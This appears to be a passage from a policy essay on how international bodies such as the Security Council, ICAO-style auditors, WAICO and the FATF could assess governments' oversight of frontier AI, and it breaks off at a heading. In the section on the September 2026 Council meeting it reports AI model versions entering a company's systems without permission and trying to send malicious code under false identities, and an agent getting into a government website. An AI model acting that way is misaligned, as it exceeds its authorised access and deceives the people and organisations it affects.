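The Council has also promoted a standard that it did not write. Resolution 1617 of July 2005 was mainly about sanctions on al-Qaida and the Taliban. In one paragraph, the Council strongly urged all UN members to implement the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the money-laundering rules that IMF staff help to assess.

The FATF had only about 30 members at the time. Six of the 15 states that voted for the resolution did not belong to it: Algeria, Benin, China, the Philippines, Romania and Tanzania. The Philippines had been on the FATF's list of uncooperative countries until February of that year. The vote therefore gave the FATF's rules backing the group could not have provided by itself.

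However, the paragraph is not binding, because the Council used the word "urges" rather than "decides". The Council also added no reports or visits, because the FATF already had a way to evaluate countries. The Council could urge countries to follow a frontier AI standard in the same way, though perhaps not soon, since the FATF's recommendations were 15 years old when the Council took them up.

Russia and China, both permanent members, had little reason to block the paragraph. Russia had joined the FATF in 2003, and China was an observer preparing to join. A group that excluded China would find it much harder to get its AI standard into a resolution.

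### The meeting of September 23, 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). As Council president, France called a ministers' meeting on September 23, 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

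France had to explain why this was a matter of peace and security. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to get, which brings AI within the Council's usual concerns, the Center on International Cooperation reported. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, and to versions of Anthropic's Claude model that had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. Both developers had promised better security. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments had heard of every incident.

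The argument about weapons is the stronger of the two, because the Council has already found that their spread to non-state actors threatens the peace. A break-in at one company does not clearly threaten the peace, although a swarm of agents that disabled a power grid might. *Aware but Unwired*, a report from the Center on International Cooperation published the same month, lists what Article 39 means for AI among the questions the Council has not worked out.

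Four people briefed the ministers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised their proposals:

- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities.
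- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control. Amodei also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did.

They disagreed about the causes. Developers often say competition prevents them from slowing down. Bengio replied that the race was "the product of choices" made by the companies themselves (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Delangue worried more about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful systems. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones were more restricted (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of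 Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026).

The proposals overlap with two requirements of the sample standard, outside testing and incident reports. Amodei's idea of verification comes closest to assessing governments. Developers also have an interest in common rules that burden their rivals equally, so their support does not prove that such rules would be strict. But their support makes it harder for a government to reject them by arguing that its industry could not cope.

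The American government refused on other grounds. Kratsios, the White House adviser, warned that dialogue on AI, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position, asking for a framework with broad support, the UN as its main channel, and a larger voice for developing countries. Fu also invited more states to join the AI organisation that China has launched in Shanghai, Xinhua reported. China Daily (2026) had quoted similar support for the UN at the end of July.

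China's position is less favourable to an assessor than it sounds. Fu told the Council in September that exclusive groups should not force countries to take sides. On November 24, Fu again called the UN the main channel, but also opposed technological barriers, overly broad ideas of national security and interference in other states' internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). A club that cut off chips to badly rated countries would conflict with most of these positions, and placing foreign examiners in a Chinese developer's offices might count as interference in China's internal affairs.

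According to Xinhua, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on human control of AI for itself, and that talks should be held between governments and run by consensus. Among the permanent members, only Britain and France asked for common rules with some force. Support among the elected members is also uncertain. When Slovenia drafted a statement on AI and security in December 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece joined it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

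### What the veto leaves possible

A Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Abstentions do not block it. The veto does not apply to procedural questions such as the agenda, so the United States could not have vetoed the September meeting that France held.

An AI resolution would therefore need a text that the United States and China at least tolerate and that Russia, France and Britain don't veto. Given what the United States and China said in September, it would have to be narrow. A duty on every state to stop non-state actors from using AI to build biological weapons might pass, since it would add little to resolution 1540. A duty to report cross-border incidents is also conceivable, because the United States and China have agreed on a channel for such incidents between themselves. Giving foreigners the power to judge whether a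 government tests its models properly looks unachievable for now.

The Security Council could still be an option despite American hostility to global governance. The Bush administration distrusted the UN but still proposed resolution 1540, which let it shape rules for every other country while keeping a veto over later Council action. The present administration could reason similarly if it had a text it wanted others to follow.

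Enforcement would be far more lopsided. If a state ignored the resolution, the Council would need another vote to impose sanctions, and any permanent member could veto those too. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could therefore each block penalties against themselves indefinitely, and might do the same for their allies. The Council could threaten sanctions over a poorly guarded data centre in an isolated country, but not easily over one that an American or Chinese company had built in an allied country.

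A permanent member can also shut down an assessor that becomes inconvenient. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, after the panel had reported on arms that Russia was getting from there. Thirteen of the 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. An AI body should therefore have a mandate with no end date, so that closing it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

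The Center on International Cooperation concludes in *Aware but Unwired* that the Security Council's permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated AI body. It instead recommends regular briefings on AI and more work for the Council's existing experts. The 1540 experts could, for instance, add a question about AI and biological weapons to their matrix, though they know more about export controls and laboratories than about frontier models.

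On paper, the Council has the strongest mandate and the widest reach of any candidate. It has potentially enormous leverage over most states because it can order an embargo, but it has none over the two countries with the leading developers.

### A review that nearly every state accepts

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva, runs the universal periodic review. The General Assembly created both in 2006 by 170 votes to four, with the United States voting against. All 193 UN members, including the United States, took part in the first three rounds of the review, which ended in 2022, and the fourth is under way.

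Each state is reviewed about every five years. The government writes a report on its human rights record, and the UN's human rights office adds one document from UN sources and another from campaigners and other outside groups. Any other state can then question the government's delegation and make recommendations during a session of three and a half hours. Three states, drawn by lot, help write the record of the session. The government declares which recommendations it supports and merely "notes" the rest. At the next review, other states can ask what happened to the recommendations.

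Governments accept this partly because they are all treated the same way, and partly because it demands little of them. The reviewers are diplomats, not specialists, and have no inspection files to read. Friendly governments use their speaking time for praise. At China's review in January 2024, more than 160 delegations wanted to speak, and each got 45 seconds. China received over 400 recommendations and accepted roughly two-thirds. Nobody outside China decides whether it has carried them out.

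The record of full participation ended in November 2025, when the United States stayed away from its review. The Human Rights Council rescheduled the review for 2026, but it is unclear whether the United States has returned. A country that misses its review can still take part later, as Israel did in October 2013 after missing its January date.

The General Assembly could create a similar review for frontier AI by majority vote. It would cover more countries than the OECD's committees, and China could hardly object to a procedure that treats every state equally. The existing review could take up AI sooner, but only on questions of human rights. A government that lets companies release untested models may be failing to protect people's lives, but physical security at a data centre would be hard to treat as a human rights issue. Neither review would have technical expertise of its own. Their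 influence on a government would depend on how much it minded hearing the same complaint from dozens of others.

### The sample standard at the UN

Suppose the developer state is a permanent member and has allowed the Council to adopt the four requirements, with a committee and a matrix like those of resolution 1540. The matrix would have one cross for the state's reporting law and another for the penalty, but it would not show that six of the 20 incident reports were late. If the state invited experts for a visit like those under resolution 1373, they could find the late reports in the log. Their report would then go to a committee that includes the developer state. These committees decide by consensus, so the state's diplomats could hold up any sentence about its failings.

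The experts could ask for the reports from outside tests, and the state could decline. The Scientific Panel's members could read whatever the developer had published and say in general terms that such tests are weak, but they could not tell the state what to do about it.

The state with the data centres would feel more pressure. The matrix would show that its security rules were still a draft, and the Council could set a deadline for finishing them. If the state missed it, most Council members might be ready to consider penalties, unless the foreign firms in those data centres came from a permanent member that wanted them left alone.

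The periodic review would let the user state's ambassador ask the developer state in public why a company had not answered letters about an incident at a hospital, which none of the Council's procedures allows. Australia, whose prime minister said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, might have used such an opening. But the ambassador would have perhaps a minute to speak, and if the developer state promised to look into the matter, the next chance to ask would come about five years later.

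## A new organisation modelled on aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has 193 member states and audits how each of them supervises its airlines, aircraft, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors examine the national authority that decides which planes may fly, much as an assessor of AI oversight would examine the authority responsible for developers. ICAO publishes a score after each audit, whereas most of the Security Council's counter-terrorism visits result in a confidential report.

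*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new organisation that would adapt the aviation audit system to frontier AI. Since then, 21 countries have asked governments to consider founding a body that could check compliance, and China has founded an AI organisation with different aims.

### How ICAO audits a government

The Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, commits members to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable and to notify ICAO when they depart from an international standard. The treaty does not mention audits. ICAO's assembly added them by a resolution in 1998, and the compulsory programme began in 1999. Members sign a memorandum that lets the auditors in.

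Before a visit, the government describes its aviation industry and assesses itself against several hundred audit questions. These cover eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, staff licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports. One question might be whether the authority has a written procedure for certifying an airline. The auditors would then want to see files showing that inspectors had followed it.

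The team usually spends a week or two in the country. It interviews inspectors, reads their case files and visits a few companies to see whether the authority's records match what is there. Each applicable question is then marked satisfactory or not satisfactory, and ICAO calls the resulting percentage "effective implementation":

$$\text{EI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{satisfactory answers}}{\text{applicable questions}}$$

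A country that satisfies 600 of 800 applicable questions scores 75 percent. Auditors skip the questions on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. Under the same rule, the user state would not lose points over model weights it doesn't hold. Because the auditors decide which questions apply, the government could not abuse the rule as easily as it could in an ITU questionnaire.

ICAO also sorts the questions into eight "critical elements". Five concern what a state has set up, such as laws, trained staff and technical guidance. The other three concern the authority's work in licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems. A state with excellent laws would therefore still lose points if its inspectors did not carry out inspections.

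An average score can hide one serious gap, which was a weakness of the ITU's cybersecurity index. ICAO has a separate finding for such gaps, called a significant safety concern. It applies when a state lets an airline or other licence holder keep operating below minimum standards and this puts international flights at immediate risk. The state gets a short time to respond. If it does not fix the problem, ICAO posts the concern on its public website, whatever the country's overall score.

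After an audit, the government writes a plan to correct the failings, and ICAO checks progress through later visits or documents and organises help. When a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan led to a significant safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train Kyrgyz officials. Three other countries donated courses, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern.

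Trager and colleagues cite the fall in aviation accidents worldwide, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that the audits improved safety, because they existed for only the last twenty of those years, and aircraft, radar and pilot training also improved greatly over the period.

Such audits can miss a regulator's overreliance on the companies it oversees. ICAO audited the United States in 2007 and gave it a high score. The American aviation authority later certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional inquiry found that the authority had delegated too much of the certification to Boeing. An auditor of the developer state could make the same mistake by giving a good score to a capable AI authority that relies on the developer's own tests.

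### American ratings and Thailand's airlines

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its members can keep foreign airlines out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign governments since 1992, seven years before ICAO's compulsory audits began. For each country whose airlines fly, or want to fly, to the United States, it checks staff licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness against ICAO's standards.

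The FAA rates countries as either Category 1 or Category 2. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply for new American routes in the normal way. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. China and the European Union have related rules. Chinese law, for example, recognises a foreign crew licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

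Both ICAO and the FAA assessed Thailand. ICAO's auditors visited in January 2015 and found that the Thai aviation department had certified airlines without properly checking that they met safety standards. Thailand had satisfactory results on only about a third of the applicable audit questions. Within two months, Japan and South Korea had stopped Thai airlines from adding certain flights. ICAO published a significant safety concern on June 18, and the FAA lowered Thailand to Category 2 on December 1.

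The Thai government replaced the department with a new authority, which re-examined the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, and Thailand scored about 65 percent in a later check. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

The American downgrade probably hurt Thailand less than the measures taken by Japan and South Korea, which were much more important markets and had acted on the audit before ICAO published its concern. Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October 2015, before the downgrade, and the EU decided that December not to ban Thai airlines. A club of AI powers would similarly have the most influence over a state that depends on its markets, and much less over one that could trade elsewhere.

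A low ICAO score doesn't automatically lead to a bad American rating. India's score fell to about 57 percent after an audit in late 2017, but the FAA kept the country in Category 1. The score rose to about 85 percent in 2022. The FAA had earlier downgraded India to Category 2 for over a year, starting in 2014, partly because the Indian authority had too few full-time inspectors. Governments that want to use an audit for trade decisions evidently still prefer to make their own judgment.

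### An organisation to certify governments

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. It would first check whether a state had written the international standards into law, and then whether its regulators could reliably enforce them. Under the proposal, it would also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for money laundering. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which such a regime would regulate.

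The organisation would write the standards together with national regulators and companies, because most of the necessary expertise is in a few firms. One version would require each state to license three things:

- **Models** trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations. The developer would describe the planned training in advance, and the developer or an outside party would assess the risks.
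- **Companies** that train such models. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they had followed earlier rules.
- **Data centres** above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for their chips, protect the models they hold and report customers who train frontier models.

The suggested threshold for models now looks low, at a tenth of the EU's current threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for a frontier model. The authors expected to adjust it as algorithms improved. The third licence matches the sample standard's requirement on data centres fairly well, but the first does not require outside testing.

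National regulators would do the daily monitoring. A state without the necessary staff could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties itself. This would suit a state that hosts several large data centres but has nobody who knows how to inspect them.

Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and they could refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to it. The export rules might resemble the agreements on missile and chemical technology, in which members tell one another about refused sales so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply turn to another.

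The most original part of the design is that Trager and colleagues would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each would rather let the others bear the cost. Under this design, enforcement would be the default, and governments would need to cooperate to avoid it. Trager and colleagues cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues' *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work.

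The paper acknowledges that this makes the arrangement fragile. If one or two of the largest markets left, other members might drop their restrictions too, because keeping them would become expensive.

### Protecting developers' secrets

Inspectors who understand a frontier model well enough to judge its safety could also learn how to build one. A government might send an official to the organisation for that purpose. Some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to learn about nuclear technology.

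The proposal's main safeguard is to keep foreigners out of the leading companies. The American and Chinese authorities would each examine their own country's developers, and the new organisation would examine the authorities. The organisation would therefore have to judge each authority's work from whatever evidence that authority chose to show.

Secrets could still leak through the standards. If a company found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold should fall, but if its government explained why, rivals would learn that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the IAEA's handling of national intelligence. A few staff who had signed confidentiality agreements would see the material and face penalties for leaking it, and a government could brief the director in private. The government could also recommend a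 threshold without giving the technical explanation, though other members would have less reason to accept it.

The authors expect these measures to help but not fully solve the problem. Some standards can be checked without secret information, for example by testing whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack. For others, they think a leading state would sometimes refuse to share information even when the public would benefit.

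### Trade law and unwilling states

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid governments from discriminating between foreign suppliers, so a ban on goods from uncertified states would need a justification. Trager and colleagues point to exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security interests. A WTO panel would weigh how important the ban's goal is, how much the ban contributes to that goal, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a well-designed ban would probably pass, especially if it followed an agreed international standard.

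This is plausible for a ban on an untested model. It is much harder to defend for a shirt from a factory that used the model to plan its deliveries, because the shirt is no more dangerous than any other. Customs officers also couldn't tell whether the factory had used the model. The authors acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could avoid much of the difficulty by restricting only models and services sold directly to customers, but this would put less pressure on states that export other goods.

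A country that sells neither would have little to lose from an import ban. The proposal's case for joining is that membership would be cheap for such a country, particularly if the organisation did its inspections, and would keep advanced chips and AI products available to it. The proposal also calls for the organisation, or a sister body, to share safe AI technology with poorer members. These are reasonable inducements for most states that use AI, but they would do little to persuade a country that already had enough chips and wanted to attract developers by having no rules.

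The leading AI powers are the hardest to persuade to join. To reassure them, the proposal would leave their own regulators in charge, and it suggests reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A smaller group of states could also start without them. The authors concede that the permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than they had on aviation or nuclear power.

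The proposal assumed that leading AI states were already starting to regulate and would probably have licensing or something close to it within a few years. Three years later, the United States still has no federal law on frontier models. An honest assessor might have to deny it a certificate, and every certified member would then have to ban products that use American AI. Most governments would rather abandon the organisation or certify the United States anyway.

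### An audit of the three sample states

A new organisation using ICAO's method could write ten audit questions for each of the sample standard's four requirements. The developer state would satisfy 34 of the 40, a score of 85 percent. Two of its failures would concern the six incident reports that arrived late. The other four would concern the power to stop a release, which the authority formally holds but has never used, and for which it has no procedure or trained staff.

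An 85 percent score would reassure most readers, even though the authority might be unable to act in an emergency. The organisation could add an equivalent of aviation's "significant safety concern" for states that knowingly let a company keep offering a model that skipped the required tests. Other governments could then bar the model without waiting for the next full audit. But if the developer had already published the weights, nobody could withdraw them the way an authority grounds an aircraft.

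In the data-centre state, auditors would skip most questions on testing and concentrate on security. They would find that the security rules were still in draft and that there were no inspections. They would then visit a site to see how far its security fell short, as ICAO's auditors visit an airport. If foreign customers or chip suppliers read the audit results, the government would have a strong reason to finish the rules.

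The auditors would check the user state's law admitting only models tested abroad, and ask how its officials confirm that the tests took place. The officials might rely on the developer state for this. The user state could then use the developer state's audit, which would probably be more useful to it than its own score.

### The call by 21 countries

On September 22, 2026, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The first signature was from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, followed by those of Finland's president and prime minister. The other signatories include Friedrich Merz for Germany, Mark Carney for Canada, Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission, and the heads of government of Singapore, Australia, the Netherlands and Spain (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

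The statement made three requests, addressed to different parties:

1. AI companies should adopt transparent safety measures. These include mandatory tests before a model's launch and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
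3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body. It would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The first two requests resemble the sample standard's requirements on outside testing and incident reports. The third comes closest to creating an assessor, but it is only a request that governments "consider" one. It also leaves unclear whether the body would verify compliance by companies or by governments. A body that assessed companies would need inspectors with access to models, while one that assessed governments could work much like ICAO.

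The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The absence of the United States and China matters most. The United Kingdom's absence is odder because Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

The signatories have some leverage. The EU is a large market for AI services, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that every manufacturer of the most advanced chips needs. But a European rule that kept out American models would hurt European firms that use them, and the Dutch government has made its main decisions on chip machines under heavy American pressure.

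The call has had little visible effect so far. At the Security Council meeting the next day, the United States rejected global governance of AI, while China asked for the UN to be the main channel for it. No government appears to have put forward a draft text for the new body by early December 2026, and Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact does not name such a body. Supporters could raise the idea again at the UN's AI dialogue in New York in May 2027.

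### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

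Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members. China's legislature had just ratified the agreement, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was taking the lead in ratifying it (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), so many of the other signatories have probably not ratified it yet.

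The agreement creates only a Council and a Secretariat. The Council can take decisions only in a plenary session attended by at least two-thirds of the members. It seeks consensus first, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide (Magliveras, 2026). With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then be enough. China has no veto under this rule, although it hosts the organisation and will presumably pay for much of it.

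Neither organ is an inspectorate, and the official Chinese summary mentions no power to assess states. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives. China says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries.

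The Council might still be able to set up voluntary reviews, since the founding purposes mention governance and safety. A compulsory audit would be much harder to justify on that basis. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Chinese government's opposition to interference in other states' affairs.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned WAICO with 14 other international AI texts and bodies. They scored how much each emphasised sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act -2 and the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0. They concluded that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine a focus on development with membership open to any state, regardless of its political values.

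They also gave each body up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point, but they wrote in June 2026, before the signing. The founding agreement now provides for at least a secretariat and voting rules, so the low score is out of date. The score for emphasis may be less outdated, and it suggests that checking other governments' safety rules was never WAICO's main purpose.

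WAICO could nevertheless become an obstacle to a world assessor. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. Many developing countries may feel that WAICO gives them one while requiring little of them. If Western governments later founded a stricter organisation, a state that hosts data centres could join WAICO instead and still present itself as a responsible member of an AI body.

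### Founding a body or extending an old one

A new treaty can be written quickly but take years to come into force. Delegates from 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944, but it took effect only in 1947, after enough governments had ratified it. Compulsory audits came half a century later. WAICO took a year to go from proposal to signature, and ratifications were still pending in November 2026. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by resolution rather than by treaty, presented its preliminary report within eleven months.

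Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that formal treaties are less likely to succeed today than when governments founded ICAO, and that the choice of institutional model matters less than the functions AI governance needs. A company facing regulation may well prefer a loose network of bodies to one strict assessor. But treaties are indeed difficult, because the US Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote.

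Governments don't always need a treaty to set up an international body. Trager and colleagues note that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, was formed without one, and they consider an independent non-profit organisation for AI. Such a body could not oblige a state to admit auditors, but it could audit states that agreed. ICAO's audits are based on a resolution and signed memoranda, so an existing organisation can also add serious assessments without amending its treaty if the subject is already within its field.

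The main advantage of a new body is that its mandate could be written for AI oversight. The IMF would have to show that such oversight affects economic stability, and the ITU would have to connect it with telecommunications. A new organisation's founding text could explicitly cover outside testing, incident reports, the power to stop a release and the security of model weights. From the start, it could also give auditors the right to see case files, which members of an existing organisation would be reluctant to grant.

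Money would probably not be the main obstacle. As a rough illustration, if each audit took five people eight weeks, including preparation and writing, auditing 193 states every three years would take fewer than 60 full-time auditors. Annual audits of the 30 states with the most important developers and data centres would take about 26. A new body would also need managers, offices and secure computers, which an existing one already has. Either body would struggle to hire auditors who can recognise a poor model test.

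Membership is the strongest argument for using an existing organisation. The ITU and the UN already include nearly every state, while a new body would start with no members. ICAO became well established without the Soviet Union, which stayed away from the 1944 Chicago conference and joined only in 1970. Such a long absence may matter more for frontier AI, because an assessor that lacked either the United States or China for 26 years would miss much of the risk.

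The history of nuclear weapons suggests why a major power might refuse to join. In 1946, the United States proposed to the UN that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because both superpowers had become vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. American and Chinese leaders may not yet see frontier AI as a shared threat that they should keep from spreading.

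*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Chinese-hosted World Internet Conference, recommends a UN-centred system. Its contributors include experts from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state institutes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the work, had also helped write the proposal for an International AI Organization. The two proposals are compatible because a UN resolution could create a new assessor, but American opposition to UN work on AI makes that route difficult.

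The best compromise is probably a new forum inside an existing organisation. The tax Forum uses the OECD's secretariat but has its own members, and none of them can block a report. An AI forum could do the same and use ICAO's method of audit questions, visits and public warnings. It could start within a year or two of a decision, when a treaty body might still be waiting for ratifications. But both the United States and China would need to accept the host, and China would be harder to persuade to accept the OECD's secretariat for AI than it was for tax.

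## Whether a world body can carry rules written by a few AI powers

Even a new forum inside an existing organisation would need a written standard to assess countries against, and a small club of AI powers will probably write it. The forum, with its wide membership, would then extend the club's standard to other countries. The strongest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has only about 40 members, though more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its money-laundering rules.

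### How a FATF rule reaches 200 jurisdictions

FATF's Recommendation 16 requires banks that send money abroad to pass on information about who is paying whom, so that investigators can trace the payment. FATF's members decide on such rules by consensus, in private. In June 2026 they approved a public consultation on guidance for a stricter version of Recommendation 16 (FATF, 2026).

Namibia is not a FATF member, so it had no vote on the rule. But it belongs to the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group, one of nine regional bodies whose members commit to FATF's recommendations. Namibia therefore has to write the rule into its own law, and its supervisors have to make sure local banks obey it.

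Evaluators later examine how well the country has done this. They are legal and financial experts from other countries, staff of FATF and the regional bodies, and officers of organisations such as the IMF or the World Bank, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. They read documents, visit the country and check its laws against the recommendations. They also grade the country on 11 practical outcomes, such as whether supervisors catch banks that break the rules. FATF or the regional body then debates and adopts the evaluators' report.

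FATF may put a country with serious failings on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their failings by a deadline, and FATF removes a country once a visiting team has confirmed the work. In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. The black list is for countries that don't cooperate. FATF asks governments to have their banks apply extra checks to these countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. Iran still faced countermeasures in June, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

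The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989. For its first eleven years, its members relied on peer reviews and on studies of how criminals move money, and only later did it begin listing uncooperative countries as a penalty. A similar club for AI could also delay penalties, but probably not for that long.

### What grey-listing costs

FATF cannot fine a country. Grey-listing does its damage, if it does any, through foreign banks and investors who become more cautious. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated the loss for the IMF. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing, of which FATF had grey-listed 28. Their model was:

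$$y_{i,t} = \alpha d_{i,t} + x_{i,t}'\beta + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *y* is the foreign capital that flows into country *i* in quarter *t*, as a percentage of that quarter's GDP. The variable *d* equals 1 around the time of a grey-listing and 0 otherwise, *x* stands for the control variables, *μ* for the fixed characteristics of each country and *ε* for everything else. The coefficient *α* is the effect of grey-listing.

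That effect is hard to isolate, because a country in trouble may lose investors and attract FATF's attention at the same time. Kida and Paetzold therefore started with 2,842 possible controls, built from data such as interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. They used lasso, a machine learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, first to find the controls that best predicted capital inflows and then to find those that best predicted grey-listing. They kept both sets.

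They found that inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, this is $760 million less foreign capital each quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 4 percent of GDP. The estimate falls to 4.8 percent if one quarter on each side of the listing is counted and rises to 8.2 percent if four are. It could also be too high if something outside the 2,842 variables, such as a corruption scandal, both scared off investors and led to the listing.

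A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), found a much smaller drop in inflows, 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, using similar methods with additional data on bank transactions and currency trading. A comparison of flows immediately before and after FATF published its decision showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

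Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, explained why a list without legal force might work. If banks trust FATF's judgment, they move money out of listed countries, and governments that compete for capital then change their laws. According to Kida and Paetzold, Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by around 15 to 16 percent, based on 39 countries, ten of them listed. Because this is a share of inflows rather than GDP, it can't be compared directly with the other estimates. Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. For an AI standard, that finding matters more than the lost capital, since a club would want governments to change their laws.

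Some researchers have found no loss. A later test with a fuller record of listings found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks consult many lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers, so they may learn little from FATF's list. Governments may be changing their laws for fear of a loss that often doesn't happen. Most likely, grey-listing does moderate harm to small, open developing economies, and most governments expect greater harm.

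### Six premises

The case for a similar arrangement for frontier AI depends on six premises:

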